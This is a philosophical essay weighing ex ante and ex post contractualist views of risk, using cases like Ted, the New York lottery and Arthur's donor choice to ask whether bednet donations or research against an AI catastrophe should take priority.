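Curran discounts each claim first and then asks whether it is relevant. She credits the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk with the objection that a partially aggregative view could test relevance first and discount afterwards. Both the citizens and the patients stand to lose their lives, so before discounting their claims are equally strong and all relevant. Discounting then reduces the citizens' claims to a total of 100,000,000 × 0.0000005, or fifty, and the patients' to almost ten, so the view favors the research. The objection does not help anyone who rejects aggregation entirely, because non-aggregative views do not use a relevance test.

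Curran replies with a case about a remote island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over the island would save many passengers a lot of time, at a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. Surely the airlines may use the route. But if we judge relevance before discounting claims by their probability, we ignore the passengers' convenience because it is irrelevant next to the islander's death. Nothing is left to weigh against the islander's claim, however heavily we discount it. We could then never impose any risk of serious harm for the sake of a smaller benefit.

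This does show that some discounting must come early. An unlikely death should not exclude smaller claims as if it were certain. But there are at least two ways to allow the flight path without accepting Curran's verdict about Arthur.

We could judge relevance separately within each possible outcome. In the outcome where no plane falls, the islander has no complaint, so the passengers' claims count. Because that outcome is almost certain, discounting barely weakens the passengers' claims, and enough of them will outweigh the islander's heavily discounted claim. So the flight path is permissible, even though we judged relevance before discounting. In Arthur's case, the citizens' claims count in the outcome where the research prevents the catastrophe, and the research still wins by fifty to ten.

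The same feature gives the wrong answer in other cases. Steuwer imagines that Anne, a miner, is trapped underground and almost certainly alive, and that we can either rescue her or cure a large number of sore throats. In the unlikely outcome where she is already dead, no stronger claim competes with the sore throats, so they count. Suppose that death has a strength of 100 and a sore throat 0.01, as before, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Anne is dead. Her claim has a strength of 99.9. Each sore throat counts for only 0.00001, but ten million of them add up to 100, so we would have to leave her in the mine. Every real rescue has some chance of failure, so on this approach partial aggregation would have almost no practical use.

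A mixed rule does better. It uses an unlikely harm's discounted strength to decide whether the harm excludes smaller claims, and its full size to decide whether the harm is itself too small to count. The islander's one-in-a-billion chance of death, say, then does not exclude the passengers' claims, and the flight path goes ahead. Anne's claim does exclude the sore throats, because she is very probably alive. The citizens' claims count against the patients', because the citizens stand to lose their lives. Francis, who bases claims on prospects but relevance on possible outcomes, also counts small risks of death. This kind of rule does not avoid Steuwer's ambulance problem, and it lets tiny chances of catastrophe outweigh lives that we could almost certainly save. Curran finds that outweighing disrespectful to the ten patients, but the island case gives us no reason to share her reaction, so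 she has to rely on the sacrifice test and on what Arthur could say to the patients.

Discounting claims by their probability first has problems too. Steuwer describes a sinking ship with 10,000 people aboard, of whom at most one is still alive, and there is an even chance that nobody is. We can attempt a rescue or give a small, certain benefit to a very large group. If each named person's claim depends on her chance of being the survivor, it shrinks to one twenty-thousandth of its full strength. All 10,000 claims may then be irrelevant, in which case we would abandon the ship. Yet we would have attempted the rescue if only one person had been aboard, with the same even chance of being alive.

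The natural remedy is to recognise a single claim at half strength, belonging to the survivor, whoever that is. Steuwer objects that this works only if the survivor's loss would be the same whoever it was. Suppose instead that one passenger would lose a limb, another would become paraplegic, and another would die. These outcomes differ in ways that matter morally, so we must discount them separately, and the claims shrink again even though every possible loss is grave. He concludes that ex post partial aggregation is far from a well-developed alternative, and takes this as support for the ex ante view. If he is right, the longtermist must again rely on claims that depend on each citizen's prospects. The ship case does not undermine Curran's verdict about catastrophe, where everyone would suffer the same loss in the same outcome. But it means that she cannot defend the verdict simply by saying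 that discounting always comes first.

### Which long-term projects could the ex post view favour?

On Curran's account, the ex post view can favour a project to help people in the far future if we can reasonably expect the project to spare someone a harm comparable to the one we could prevent today. Her example is again money left in a trust. The same is true of a project that protected a very large number of future people from independent risks, since some of them would almost certainly benefit. She leaves it as an empirical question whether any project aimed at the very far future can reasonably be expected to save a life.

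On her account, preventing an AI catastrophe is not such a project, because all the deaths it could prevent would occur together in one unlikely outcome, and a donation changes the probability of that outcome only very slightly. The correlation between the deaths would not be enough on its own, because if Arthur could almost certainly avert a catastrophe that was otherwise almost certain, every citizen would have a claim as strong as a patient's.

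Curran also includes pandemics and global warming among the correlated risks, and describes such events as binary or close to it. This does not fit warming very well, because rising temperatures are likely to kill some people in almost any scenario, and more people the further they rise. A large enough cut in emissions could therefore be expected to save someone. Some AI risks are not binary either. A faulty medical system or an unsafe self-driving car harms a few people at a time, and a donor who made such systems safer could reasonably expect to prevent some deaths. Curran's ex post argument therefore applies to AI safety work only where the benefit is making a single, improbable catastrophe slightly less likely.

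## Can it be right to save one known person rather than hundreds of unknown ones?

The standard ex ante view puts someone who will certainly die ahead of any number of people who each run a small risk of dying. Francis thinks this leads to a decisive objection. Suppose a random draw is about to kill 800 of the eight million people in New York, and we can either stop the draw or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, so on the ex ante view Ted's claim is ten thousand times as strong as any of theirs. Their claims are too weak to count against his, so the view implies that we should save Ted and let the 800 die.

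Francis then gives a more extreme case. A quintillion people live in the Andromeda galaxy, and a trillion of them, chosen at random, are going to die. We can either prevent these deaths or save Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million, so even if losing a hand is only a hundredth as bad as dying, Ted's claim is ten thousand times as strong as any one of theirs. Francis says that if the ex ante view therefore implies that we should save the hand, that refutes the view.

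This question is the statistical lives problem. It matters to the donor because Fischer's argument for bednets and half of Curran's argument depend on the ex ante view.

### Steuwer's defence

Steuwer defends verdicts of this kind, but only when the risk comes from real chance rather than just our ignorance. In his version of the ex ante view, the Californian with the fatal genetic predisposition has a full-strength claim, even if nobody knows who she is, because her fate is already settled. If a roulette wheel has yet to pick the victim, each person at risk has only a tiny claim.

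Steuwer describes this as the difference between doomed victims and luckless ones. We can tell luckless victims that things could easily have gone the other way, but doomed victims never had a chance. He illustrates the point with a story, which may not be true, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have carried extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. This would have doubled the survival rate, but it was rejected. He thinks the best explanation for the rejection is an objection to dooming people.

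Steuwer defends the ex ante verdict with a case in which a wheel will randomly kill ten of California's forty million people unless we let Bob Johnson lose his leg. Each Californian's risk of death is one in four million. Steuwer gives three reasons why we may save the leg.

- **Consistency.** Suppose a vaccine would spare every Californian a two-month limp, but each would run a one-in-four-million risk of dying from it. Most people would allow the vaccine, although it will kill about ten people. They would also save Bob's leg before preventing any number of temporary limps. If they also thought that preventing ten random deaths came before saving Bob's leg, their preferences would go round in a circle.
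- **Description.** If we describe the choice as ten lives against one leg, we have already assumed that outcomes are what matter. We could equally describe it as a leg against a tiny reduction in many people's risks.
- **Justifiability.** No Californian would be allowed to protect herself from a one-in-four-million risk at the cost of Bob's leg. She would have to call him an ambulance even if there were that much chance of its skidding and killing her. So she can't complain when someone else declines to protect her from the same risk.

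Francis answers the first two. Partial aggregation already produces cycles when there is no risk, so avoiding one more cycle is a weak reason to save Ted. On how to describe the case, eight million New Yorkers do face small risks, but it is also true that 800 of them will die. Francis thinks we can appeal to the second fact without assuming the ex post view.

The reply about description seems right. Anyone who thinks the 800 deaths carry no weight needs to explain why, and offering another true description that leaves them out is not enough. But neither reply addresses Steuwer's best argument, which is about justifiability. That argument has the same weakness as Curran's sacrifice test, since if everyone accepts the risk, ten people die to save a leg. It is also less persuasive when the risks are larger. The New Yorkers' risk is 400 times the one Steuwer discusses, and it is not obvious that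 a stranger must run a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death to save Ted.

Steuwer thinks that enough statistical victims could override a claim like Bob's, just as most people who believe in rights think we may override them to prevent a moral catastrophe. He adds that the ex ante view can favour statistical lives when the risks are large. Suppose you can go north and save one person, or go south and toss a coin to decide which of two people to save. Each of the two southerners has a claim at half strength, which is strong enough to be relevant, and together their claims equal the northerner's. They can also object that going north distributes the chances less equally, and Steuwer thinks this decides the case in favour of going south.

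He doesn't say how many statistical victims it takes to override a claim. For a donor, it matters just as much whether the threshold refers to expected deaths or possible deaths. Arthur's research saves fifty lives in expectation. Fifty deaths may not amount to a moral catastrophe, but the event the research makes less likely would kill 100 million people.

### Frick's second kind of reason

Johann Frick also defends an ex ante version of contractualism, but he does not want to abandon the 800. As Francis reports, Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that individual claims are only one part of morality. They give us what he calls reasons of equity, which usually favour people like Ted. He argues that we also have reasons to make people's lives go better, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can outweigh the reasons of equity and favour saving the 800.

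The difficulty is how to count the reasons of wellbeing. Lazar has pointed out that if we simply add them up, we will sometimes have to prevent headaches rather than deaths. Frick recognises that his second component must let many deaths outweigh one death without letting headaches do so. Francis replies that a theory that managed this would already combine partial aggregation with risk. We could use it on its own, and it would require us to save the 800. So either the reasons of equity are unnecessary, or Frick still needs the theory he set out to find.

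I think Francis is right that Frick's proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. But reasons of equity might still explain why we should save Ted rather than two people chosen at random, even if we should not save him rather than 800. Francis allows that his own view could give known victims limited priority, though this would make the view more complicated.

Frick's position also gives little support to opponents of existential risk work. If reasons of wellbeing can override claims in Ted's case, then showing that the children have stronger claims to bednets doesn't settle where the money should go. We would also need to know how much weight the other reasons have, and nobody can say that without the missing theory.

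### Does the ex post view respect separate persons?

Rüger, in a critical introduction to the debate in *Philosophy Compass*, treats the ex ante and ex post views as the two main opposing approaches. On the ex post view, stopping the draw in New York satisfies 800 claims against death and saving Ted satisfies one, so we should stop the draw.

Francis argues that this view conflicts with the separateness of persons, which is the usual reason for rejecting aggregation. He thinks respecting that separateness requires that only individuals have claims, and that the strength and relevance of a person's claim not depend on how many others have similar ones. He calls the second condition the Individualist Restriction on Claims. Even a utilitarian could accept it, and it is weaker than Scanlon's rule that each person objects only on her own behalf, because it lets us add up relevant claims at the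 end.

To show the conflict, Francis uses a lottery with a hundred million tickets, in which the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can stop it, or we can prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. He assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant next to near-certain death, and varies who holds the tickets:

1. Ted holds 99 million of them. He has a 99 per cent chance of dying, so the fingers are irrelevant and we must save him.
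2. Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each. There is again a 99 per cent chance that somebody will die, so the ex post view treats this like Ted's case, and the fingers are again irrelevant.
3. Bill holds one ticket, and nobody else holds any. His risk is one in a hundred million, a tenth of the risk of a fatal injury on an average American car trip. We may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital although this slightly endangers pedestrians. So the fingers must be relevant.

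But Bill has exactly the same prospects in the third case as each ticket holder has in the second. Under the Individualist Restriction, if the fingers are relevant when they compete with his claim alone, they must also be relevant when they compete with his claim and 99 million identical ones, but on the ex post view they aren't.

Otsuka replies that whoever dies in the second lottery will be a real person, so we can recognise her strong claim before we know her name. Francis asks who has this claim. Suppose it is Bill, because his ticket will come up. If he also has a strong claim when he is the only entrant, then whether we may prevent the broken fingers depends on a draw that hasn't happened yet, so the theory can't guide us. If he has a strong claim only when others enter too, its strength depends on their presence, which the restriction rules out. The same is true of every other entrant.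 Francis argues that it doesn't help to say it is indeterminate who has the claim, because each of the 99 million people definitely lacks a strong one.

Steuwer gives an example that supports the same conclusion. Polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person a separate one-in-forty-million risk of death. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance that anyone dies is only about one per cent, so the ex post view may allow that county, and any county of that size or smaller, to use the chemical. But if the state government decides for everyone, somebody will probably die, so the ex post view may forbid using the chemical, even though each resident's prospects are the same either way.

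These arguments are strong if a claim has to express how things look from one person's point of view before we act, but an ex post theorist can deny that it does. When a ticket comes up, one person loses her whole life, so the ex post theorist is counting a harm that someone suffers, unlike a person who adds up many people's headaches into a harm that nobody suffers. That seems a reasonable answer to the worry about separate persons, but it means the claim belongs to nobody in particular until the draw. Francis accepts that one can consistently reject both full aggregation and his restriction, but he challenges ex post theorists to find some other reason to ignore headaches.

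### Three kinds of strength

Francis's own view starts from the conviction that we should save the 800 New Yorkers. If we combine this with the Individualist Restriction, we get his verdict in the earlier case of the hundred Texans and the eight million New Yorkers:

1. We should stop the draw rather than save Ted, and a partially aggregative view can say this only if each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-ten-thousand risk is relevant next to his.
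2. A claim's relevance can't depend on how many other people have similar claims, so hers would still be relevant if she alone faced the risk.
3. For the same reason, her claim stays relevant if the risk is correlated, so that either all the New Yorkers die or none of them do.
4. The New Yorkers' claims are therefore relevant next to the Texans', and since they add up to more, we should save the New Yorkers.

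The third step removes the distinction between independent and correlated risks, on which Curran's ex post argument depends. Francis adds that considering the New Yorkers' lives, unlike considering sore throats, does not seem disrespectful to the Texans, even if saving the New Yorkers turns out to be wrong.

There is still a puzzle. A small risk of death is strong enough to count against a certain death, yet Bill's small risk is too weak to stop broken fingers from counting. Francis explains this by distinguishing three things we might mean by the strength of a claim:

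- its aggregative strength, or how much it adds to the total once we count it;
- its relevance-retaining strength, or how well it can keep counting against stronger claims;
- its irrelevance-making strength, or how well it can stop weaker claims from counting.

On most views, a claim's aggregative, irrelevance-making and relevance-retaining strengths are always equal. On the view he calls Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance, the first two depend on the person's expected loss, so we discount them for probability. The third depends on the worst harm she might suffer, without discounting for probability. This is a version of the mixed rule that allowed the flight path over the island.

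To work out the verdict for the Texans, we can again suppose that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100 and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor.

| | Each New Yorker | Each Texan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without help | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Aggregative strength | 0.01 | 100 |
| Irrelevance-making strength | 0.01 | 100 |
| Relevance-retaining strength | 100 | 100 |
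| Is the claim relevant? | Yes (100 against 100) | Yes (100 against 0.01) |
| Number of people | 8,000,000 | 100 |
| Total | 80,000 | 10,000 |

The New Yorkers' combined claims outweigh the Texans' by eight to one. On the standard ex ante view, each New Yorker's claim would have a strength of 0.01 for every purpose, the same as a sore throat's, and we would ignore it. On Francis's view, the probability matters only when we add up the claims. The Texans' claims would outweigh the New Yorkers' if each New Yorker's risk were below one in 80,000.

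### Two objections to Francis's view

Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we help, but we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian's claim has almost no irrelevance-making strength, so the migraines count, and if there are enough of them, then on Francis's view we should prevent them. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks that any partially aggregative view with this implication must be inadequate. He argues that it is bizarre to save a known person rather than prevent any number of migraines, but to let an unknown person die to prevent them. He also argues that such a view can't fully capture the intuition behind partial aggregation, that deaths matter more than trivial harms.

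Francis replies that a person who is certain to die has a powerful claim against being abandoned, and nobody has such a claim when the victim will be chosen at random. He thinks our intuitions recognise the difference, and gives the example of in-flight entertainment systems. The world spends between three and ten billion dollars a year on them, about 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the global economy. On one estimate, air pollution caused 3.3 million deaths in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis admits the real figures could be quite different, but thinks it is extremely plausible that at least one person dies. Yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. It would be much more plausible that we should stop if making them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people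 with a rare allergy.

This shows that people react differently to the two cases, but not that the reason is whether the victims are known. The cases also differ in that pollution has many sources, and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular factory. A fairer test would keep the chemical and the allergy but suppose that nobody knows who has the allergy. The same people would die in the same way. Francis's view implies that manufacturing may continue if enough passengers enjoy the films, but must stop once a blood test reveals who the victims are, which is hard to believe. Steuwer's version of the ex ante view does better here, because the people with the allergy are doomed whether or not anyone has tested them.

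Francis's answer to Horton also commits him to a cycle like the one Steuwer wants to avoid. We should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, and Ted rather than prevent any number of migraines, but we should prevent enough migraines rather than save the 800. Francis can repeat that partial aggregation produces cycles anyway. He also says that anyone who still thinks we must save the random Californian might do better to reject the Individualist Restriction.

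The other objection is that the verdict can depend on how we describe people. A virus will kill Superman and seriously harm everyone else in a city, but the harm to each of the others is not quite serious enough for their claims to be relevant next to certain death. You can cure either Superman or the others. You know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and you think the two are equally likely. If you assign claims by legal name, Kent and Wayne each face a 50 per cent risk of death, so the other victims' claims are relevant and you should cure them. If you instead assign a claim to "Superman", he is certain to die, so you should save him.

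Francis proposes that the descriptions we use must match each person's own assessment of her risk. Nobody in the large lottery thinks that she has a 99 per cent chance of dying, so we can't assign a claim of that strength to "the person who will lose". The proposal gives a single answer when everyone has the same information. Francis admits that it doesn't settle Superman's case, because Superman knows who he is. This may not matter much for a donor worried about extinction, because the choice of description makes no difference when the risk is so correlated.

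### What the view implies for preventing catastrophes

In Arthur's choice, Francis's view favours the AI research, because it saves more lives in expectation. Francis mentions pandemic preparedness and civil defence against nuclear war as real choices of this kind. Since relevance no longer depends on probability, no risk of death is too small to count against a certain death. Whenever lives are at stake on both sides, the right choice on this view is the one that saves more lives in expectation, as it is for a utilitarian. A donor choosing between bednets and AI research therefore needs to work out which saves more lives in expectation.

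Longtermists may be able to use a similar argument. The abstract of a 2023 University of Oxford *DPhil Seminar* talk says that the standard ex ante and ex post views fit badly with longtermism but are highly implausible. It defends an alternative non-aggregative view that is compatible with longtermism, and concludes that rejecting full aggregation does little to make longtermism less plausible.

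However, Francis's view defends catastrophe prevention only against other ways of saving lives. Each citizen's claim has too little irrelevance-making strength to exclude even a sore throat. On the illustrative scale, 600,000 sore throats total 6,000 and the citizens' claims total 5,000, so Arthur should cure the sore throats rather than fund the research. Yet he should fund the research rather than save the ten patients, and save the patients rather than cure any number of sore throats. Given these numbers, a utilitarian would also cure the sore throats, but someone who adopted partial aggregation because sore throats should never outweigh deaths will be uncomfortable with that result.

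One way to resist Francis's conclusion is to accept that we should save Ted rather than the 800. Steuwer's threshold makes this easier to accept, but only by allowing that contractualist claims can sometimes be overridden. Another way is to reject aggregation altogether. Francis assumes partial aggregation without arguing for it, so his argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks numbers never count and accepts the harsh verdicts that follow. Even then, as Otsuka suggested to Francis, a government might justify a policy of saving the greater expected number because it is in everyone's interest beforehand.

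The option with the fewest drawbacks is probably to keep the ex post view and reject the Individualist Restriction. We could then save the 800 rather than Ted and, if Curran is right about correlated risks, still tell Arthur to treat his ten patients. But we could no longer use the rule that each claim must be judged by its individual strength to explain why headaches don't count, and we would have to accept that a danger can matter less because it would kill everyone at once.

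## Are bednet donations also small risk reductions spread over many people?

Arthur's ten patients and Ted the Californian will die unless someone helps them, whereas almost everyone who receives a bednet would have survived without it. Neither the donor nor the charity ever learns whose lives the nets saved. These facts matter a great deal on the ex ante view.

### What a million dollars of nets does for each person

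Suppose a net costs $6 to buy and deliver and protects 1.8 people on average, and nets save one life for every $5,000 spent. These are round numbers for illustration, not a charity's estimates. A million dollars then buys about 167,000 nets, which cover 300,000 people and save 200 of them. Each person's chance of dying falls by 200 in 300,000, or one in 1,500.

Young children gain more, because malaria is more likely to kill them. If a sixth of the people covered are under five, that is 50,000 children. Even if all 200 lives saved were young children's, each child's risk would fall by only one in 250.

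Malaria death rates also limit how large these figures can be. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post, whom Fischer addresses as Michael, cites a spreadsheet from the charity evaluator GiveWell to say that malaria typically kills under 0.3 per cent of people a year where the Against Malaria Foundation works, and that a net lasts about two years. So even a net that removed the whole risk would lower the average recipient's chance of dying by no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

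Rethink Priorities accepts that the reductions may be fairly small. It says a donation would obviously, or almost obviously, lower several people's risk of serious harm if donors gave a thousand nets to a thousand people who would otherwise certainly die, but that giving to the charity is more like choosing recipients at random from a region. It replies that a small reduction is still a reduction, and much larger than any that existential risk work offers. That is true of Arthur's research, which lowers each citizen's risk by one in two million. A net recipient's claim is about 1,300 times as strong as a citizen's.

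However, a patient who will certainly die without treatment has a claim 1,500 times as strong as a net recipient's. If we may ignore the citizens because a net recipient's claim is 1,300 times as strong as theirs, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also ignore net recipients when a patient needs the money.

The figure of one in 1,500 also depends on the donor knowing which 300,000 people will get the nets. Suppose instead that the charity might spend the money in any of several districts with 30 million inhabitants in total. Each inhabitant has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting a net, so the donation cuts each person's risk by one in 150,000, only about thirteen times the reduction a citizen gets from Arthur's research. If the charity announced beforehand which districts it had chosen, the claims of the people living there would be a hundred times stronger, although the nets would save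 no more lives.

### Mary and the nets

The comment about Mary, whose cure costs a billion dollars, is mainly an objection to the "then AMF" half of Fischer's title. Each American's share of the cost is three dollars, close to the price of a net, so we can ask whether contractualism would have us spend the billion dollars on Mary or on nets. The commenter supposes that someone without a net has perhaps a 50 per cent chance of catching malaria and a 0.3 per cent chance of dying from it, and doubts that even a relaxed contractualism could put such people ahead of someone who is almost certain to die.

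A later commenter in the thread points out that 330 million nets, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of preventing a death, would almost certainly save at least 988,000 people. The first commenter replies that the 0.3 per cent was meant for unusually vulnerable people, and that the average is much lower. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people. On a strict ex ante view, we should still cure Mary, because no one the nets protect has a claim nearly as strong as hers.

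Rüger calls the priority of identified over unidentified lives a troubling implication of the ex ante view, and here it would decide a choice that donors could face. Fischer's defence of the ex ante view makes the problem worse for him. He says the view rests on the compelling thought that we ought to protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even if the group as a whole does worse. If so, we should help Mary, since we don't know which of the people under the nets are in danger.

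### What would a strict ex ante view fund instead?

Few patients need treatment that costs a billion dollars. The commenter guesses that someone following the theory in practice would pay more like a million dollars to save a life. The table compares four ways of spending that sum. The costs and risks for the patients are again illustrative.

| Use of $1 million | People helped | Cut in each person's risk of death | Expected lives saved |
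|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, all recipients | 300,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 200 |
| Bednets, counting only children under five | 50,000 | At most 1 in 250 | At most 200 |
| Operations at $20,000 each that cut a patient's risk of death from 50 to 5 per cent | 50 | 45 in 100 | 22.5 |
| One patient who will die without a $1 million treatment | 1 | Nearly 1 | About 1 |

A utilitarian who counts lives saved would buy the nets. Someone who considers only the strongest claim would treat the single patient first, then consider the operations, and buy the nets last.

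Cash transfers don't fit in the table, because their main benefit isn't a lower risk of death. Rethink Priorities mentions them as a more direct kind of help, since money helps a poor person whether or not they would have caught a particular disease. To compare them with nets, we can convert the reduction in risk into days of life. If a child saved from malaria gains fifty years of life, a one-in-1,500 chance of this is worth about twelve days, and a one-in-250 chance about seventy-three. Nets also prevent non-fatal illness. If the million dollars went to very poor adults instead, a thousand of them could get $1,000 each, ignoring the cost of delivery. That would plausibly do each of them more good than twelve extra days of life and some protection from fever. If so, a strict ex ante view favours cash over nets for most recipients, even though cash saves far fewer lives.

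A commenter called Jakob, who is writing a paper on limited aggregation, suggests that the ex ante view may also imply that donors should help fairly needy people they know, or people in small communities. Even if these people gained a hundred times less than the global poor, they could be so much more likely to gain that their claims were stronger. On the illustrative figures, if a donor could certainly spare a neighbour a loss one hundredth as bad as death, the neighbour's claim would be fifteen times as strong as a bednet recipient's.

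The best reply in defense of nets is that some recipients have much stronger claims than the average. Michael points out that some places where the Against Malaria Foundation works have as many as 300 cases of malaria a year for every 1,000 people. If half of the people with weakened immune systems who caught it died, protecting one of them could cut her risk of death by about 15 percentage points. Michael calls this a naive estimate, because some people catch malaria more than once a year and families may already protect a relative they know to be vulnerable. A claim that strong would be 225 times the average recipient's and would have a strength of 15 on the earlier scale, above the illustrative threshold for counting against a certain death. But this supports finding these patients and protecting them first, not distributing nets to everyone in a district.

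### Would research take claims away from people already chosen?

Another commenter worries that the ex ante view would forbid donors to look for better charities. Suppose you can certainly help A, but you consider investigating whether to help B or C instead. You think that if you investigate, you are equally likely to end up helping any of the three. Investigating would then lower A's chance of being helped from 100 per cent to 33, a loss of 67 points, while B and C would each gain only 33. On the ex ante view, A has the strongest claim, so you shouldn't investigate.

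Yet you could reach the same position in two permissible steps:

1. Consider B alone. A's chance falls from 100 per cent to 50 and B's rises from 0 to 50, so the claims are equal and you may go ahead.
2. Then consider C. A and B each fall from 50 per cent to 33, losing 17 points, while C gains 33. C now has the strongest claim, so you must go ahead.

The commenter asks whether this is a caricature of contractualism. The example assumes that research only moves the help around, but the problem remains if research also finds ways of helping more people, as real research is supposed to. Suppose investigating ten candidates would let you help three people rather than one. Each candidate would then have a 30 per cent chance of being helped. A would lose 70 percentage points and nobody else would gain more than 30, so the view still forbids the research. In general, if research gives every candidate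 an equal chance, a non-aggregative ex ante view permits it only when it would let you help at least half of them.

The worry depends on A's being the known favourite. If you haven't settled on anyone and are equally likely to choose each of the three, A starts with only a one-in-three chance and loses nothing when you investigate. Net recipients can't object much either, since each has so little to lose. If research had a 1 per cent chance of leading you to fund a particular patient's operation, her expected gain would be 0.45 in 100, almost seven times what the average recipient could lose. So the view makes research hardest to justify when the alternative is to help a known person straight away. A donor who already gives to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation is much freer to investigate other options.

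### Can Fischer keep the nets?

One response is to find a level of risk below which claims stop counting, and to show that the net recipients' risk is above it and the risk to Arthur's citizens is below it. Curran's sacrifice test may supply such a threshold. Francis uses a figure of about one in ten million for the risk of fatal injury on an average American car trip. Arthur's citizens therefore face a risk equal to about five car trips, which seems little to ask of someone who could save a stranger's life. A risk of one in 1,500 equals more than 6,000 trips, and it is much less clear that someone would have to accept that to save a stranger. If she may refuse, the net recipients' claims count against a dying patient's, and 200 expected lives outweigh one.

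This would give Fischer the ranking he wants, but it fits badly with his account of how strong claims are. By expected value, a one-in-1,500 risk of losing fifty years is no worse than the certain loss of twelve days. If the risk counts against a death, the certain loss should too, and then a few thousand people who each stood to lose twelve days could together outweigh one person's life. Many people accept partial aggregation to avoid results like that. Fischer could say that a risk of death matters more than its expected value suggests. Rethink Priorities leaves room for this by allowing that other factors almost certainly affect a claim's strength, but it doesn't argue for this one.

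Its stated reason for preferring nets is instead that, although any particular child's chance of dying of malaria may be very low, several of the people who receive nets are virtually certain to benefit. With the figures above, if the recipients' risks are independent, a million dollars will almost certainly save well over a hundred lives. This is a good reason on the ex post view, where those lives give rise to more than a hundred claims of nearly full strength against Mary's one. But Rethink Priorities assumes the ex ante view, on which it doesn't matter that somebody or other will be saved. A contractualist who wants to put nets ahead of both Arthur's research and saving Mary would do better to start from the ex post view and accept Curran's argument about correlated risks.

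In reply to Jakob, Fischer adds that cost affects the strength of a claim. Other things equal, people have weaker claims to large amounts of our money than to small ones, so Mary's claim to a billion dollars is weaker than it looks. This is plausible but hard to make precise without giving up the rest of the argument. The simplest method is to divide the cut in a person's risk by the cost of helping that person. Mary then gets one life per billion dollars, and a net recipient gets a 1,500th of a life for $3.33, or one life per $5,000. These ratios are just expected lives saved per dollar. If we treat Arthur's donation the same way, each citizen's share of the cost is tiny, and the research comes out ahead of the treatment, by fifty expected lives to ten.

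Fischer could reply that a citizen's claim is to the whole donation, because Arthur can't protect one citizen from a catastrophe without protecting them all, whereas a charity can give one person a net. This would keep the research at the bottom, but it would also count against ordinary public works. Suppose treating a reservoir would protect 300,000 people exactly as well as nets, for the same million dollars. Each resident's claim would be to a million dollars rather than $3.33, and so would be far weaker, although the residents would gain just as much. Fischer doesn't propose a formula, and a milder adjustment for cost might avoid both results, but it might not be enough to put the nets ahead of Mary.

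He also suggests asking which action contractualism favours among the options a philanthropist takes seriously, rather than among all possible actions. If the donor is choosing only between nets and existential risk work, Mary isn't relevant to the choice. This narrower comparison is enough for Fischer's modest aim of showing that existential risk work probably shouldn't get all the money. When another commenter complains that the title is misleading, he agrees that a more accurate one would mention "high impact, high confidence interventions like AMF" and be limited to cases where we have duties to help distant strangers.

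But a donor who seriously considers only these options has usually arrived at them by comparing expected lives saved, the method contractualism was supposed to replace. Appeals for named patients are common, and a contractualist donor has no obvious reason to exclude them. Fischer more or less concedes this. He says it would be a bit surprising if effective altruists, who look for the charities that do the most good per dollar, had found the ideal set of charities for an aim they never had in mind. He allows that they may have the wrong priorities even within global health, and that nobody can tell without doing the calculations.

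## Does a high probability of AI catastrophe reverse the verdict?

In Arthur's case, each citizen's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is one in a million. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is more than 100,000 times the risk in Arthur's case.

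If he is right, the people at risk are those alive now, including the children who sleep under the nets, rather than remote descendants who will probably never be born. Even where malaria is common, AI would be the greater threat to most people. If Arthur's donation halved a 10 per cent risk, each person's chance of dying would fall by five percentage points. Each person's claim would then be 75 times as strong as the average net recipient's, and nobody would need to add up small claims to justify the research.

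### Fischer's concession and Curran's reply

Fischer and his co-author at Rethink Priorities accept that work on AI takes priority if the risk and the reduction are both large enough, but they add three caveats. The catastrophe has to threaten people who already exist. The donor also has to discount the benefit heavily, since Fischer and his co-author take one basis point (one in ten thousand) as a typical reduction in risk. Experts also disagree greatly about the odds of extinction in the next several decades, and many put them quite low. Some donors may hold views on which AI work takes priority, but Fischer and his co-author doubt that most do.

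Curran concedes less. One objection is that her argument covers only risks that are tiny to begin with. She replies that the claims are weak mainly because we can reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, which may be so whether the risk is high or low.

The two positions are compatible. If a donation removes a fraction *f* of a risk *p*, each person's chance of dying falls by *f* × *p*. Curran is right that only this product matters to the strength of a claim. Fischer is right to ask about *p*, because nobody can cut a one-in-a-million risk by more than one in a million. Claims are therefore weak whenever *p* is low, and they can still be weak when *p* is high. If a donation removes a ten-thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, each person's chance of dying falls by one in 100,000, which is 1/67 of the benefit to the average recipient of a bed net.

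We also can't assume that *f* stays the same as *p* rises. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad considers the objection that it may be harder to cut a risk from 20 per cent to 10 than from 2 per cent to 1, although both cuts halve it. If a given sum reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share, a higher *p* doesn't strengthen anyone's claim.

But Curran's explanation of why the reductions are small doesn't fit this case well. She says they are small because we have limited ability to control the very far future, and a catastrophe in the next ten years is not in the far future. Someone who wants to keep her verdict needs another reason to expect a small *f*. Two obvious candidates are that nobody knows which research will work and that one donation is a small part of what the world spends.

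Curran allows extra weight for the claims of very badly off future people, but this does not help much here either. Such a weighting makes little difference among people alive today, because the child who needs a net faces the danger from AI as well as malaria and poverty. Any extra weight that the danger gives to people's claims therefore also goes to her claim to a net.

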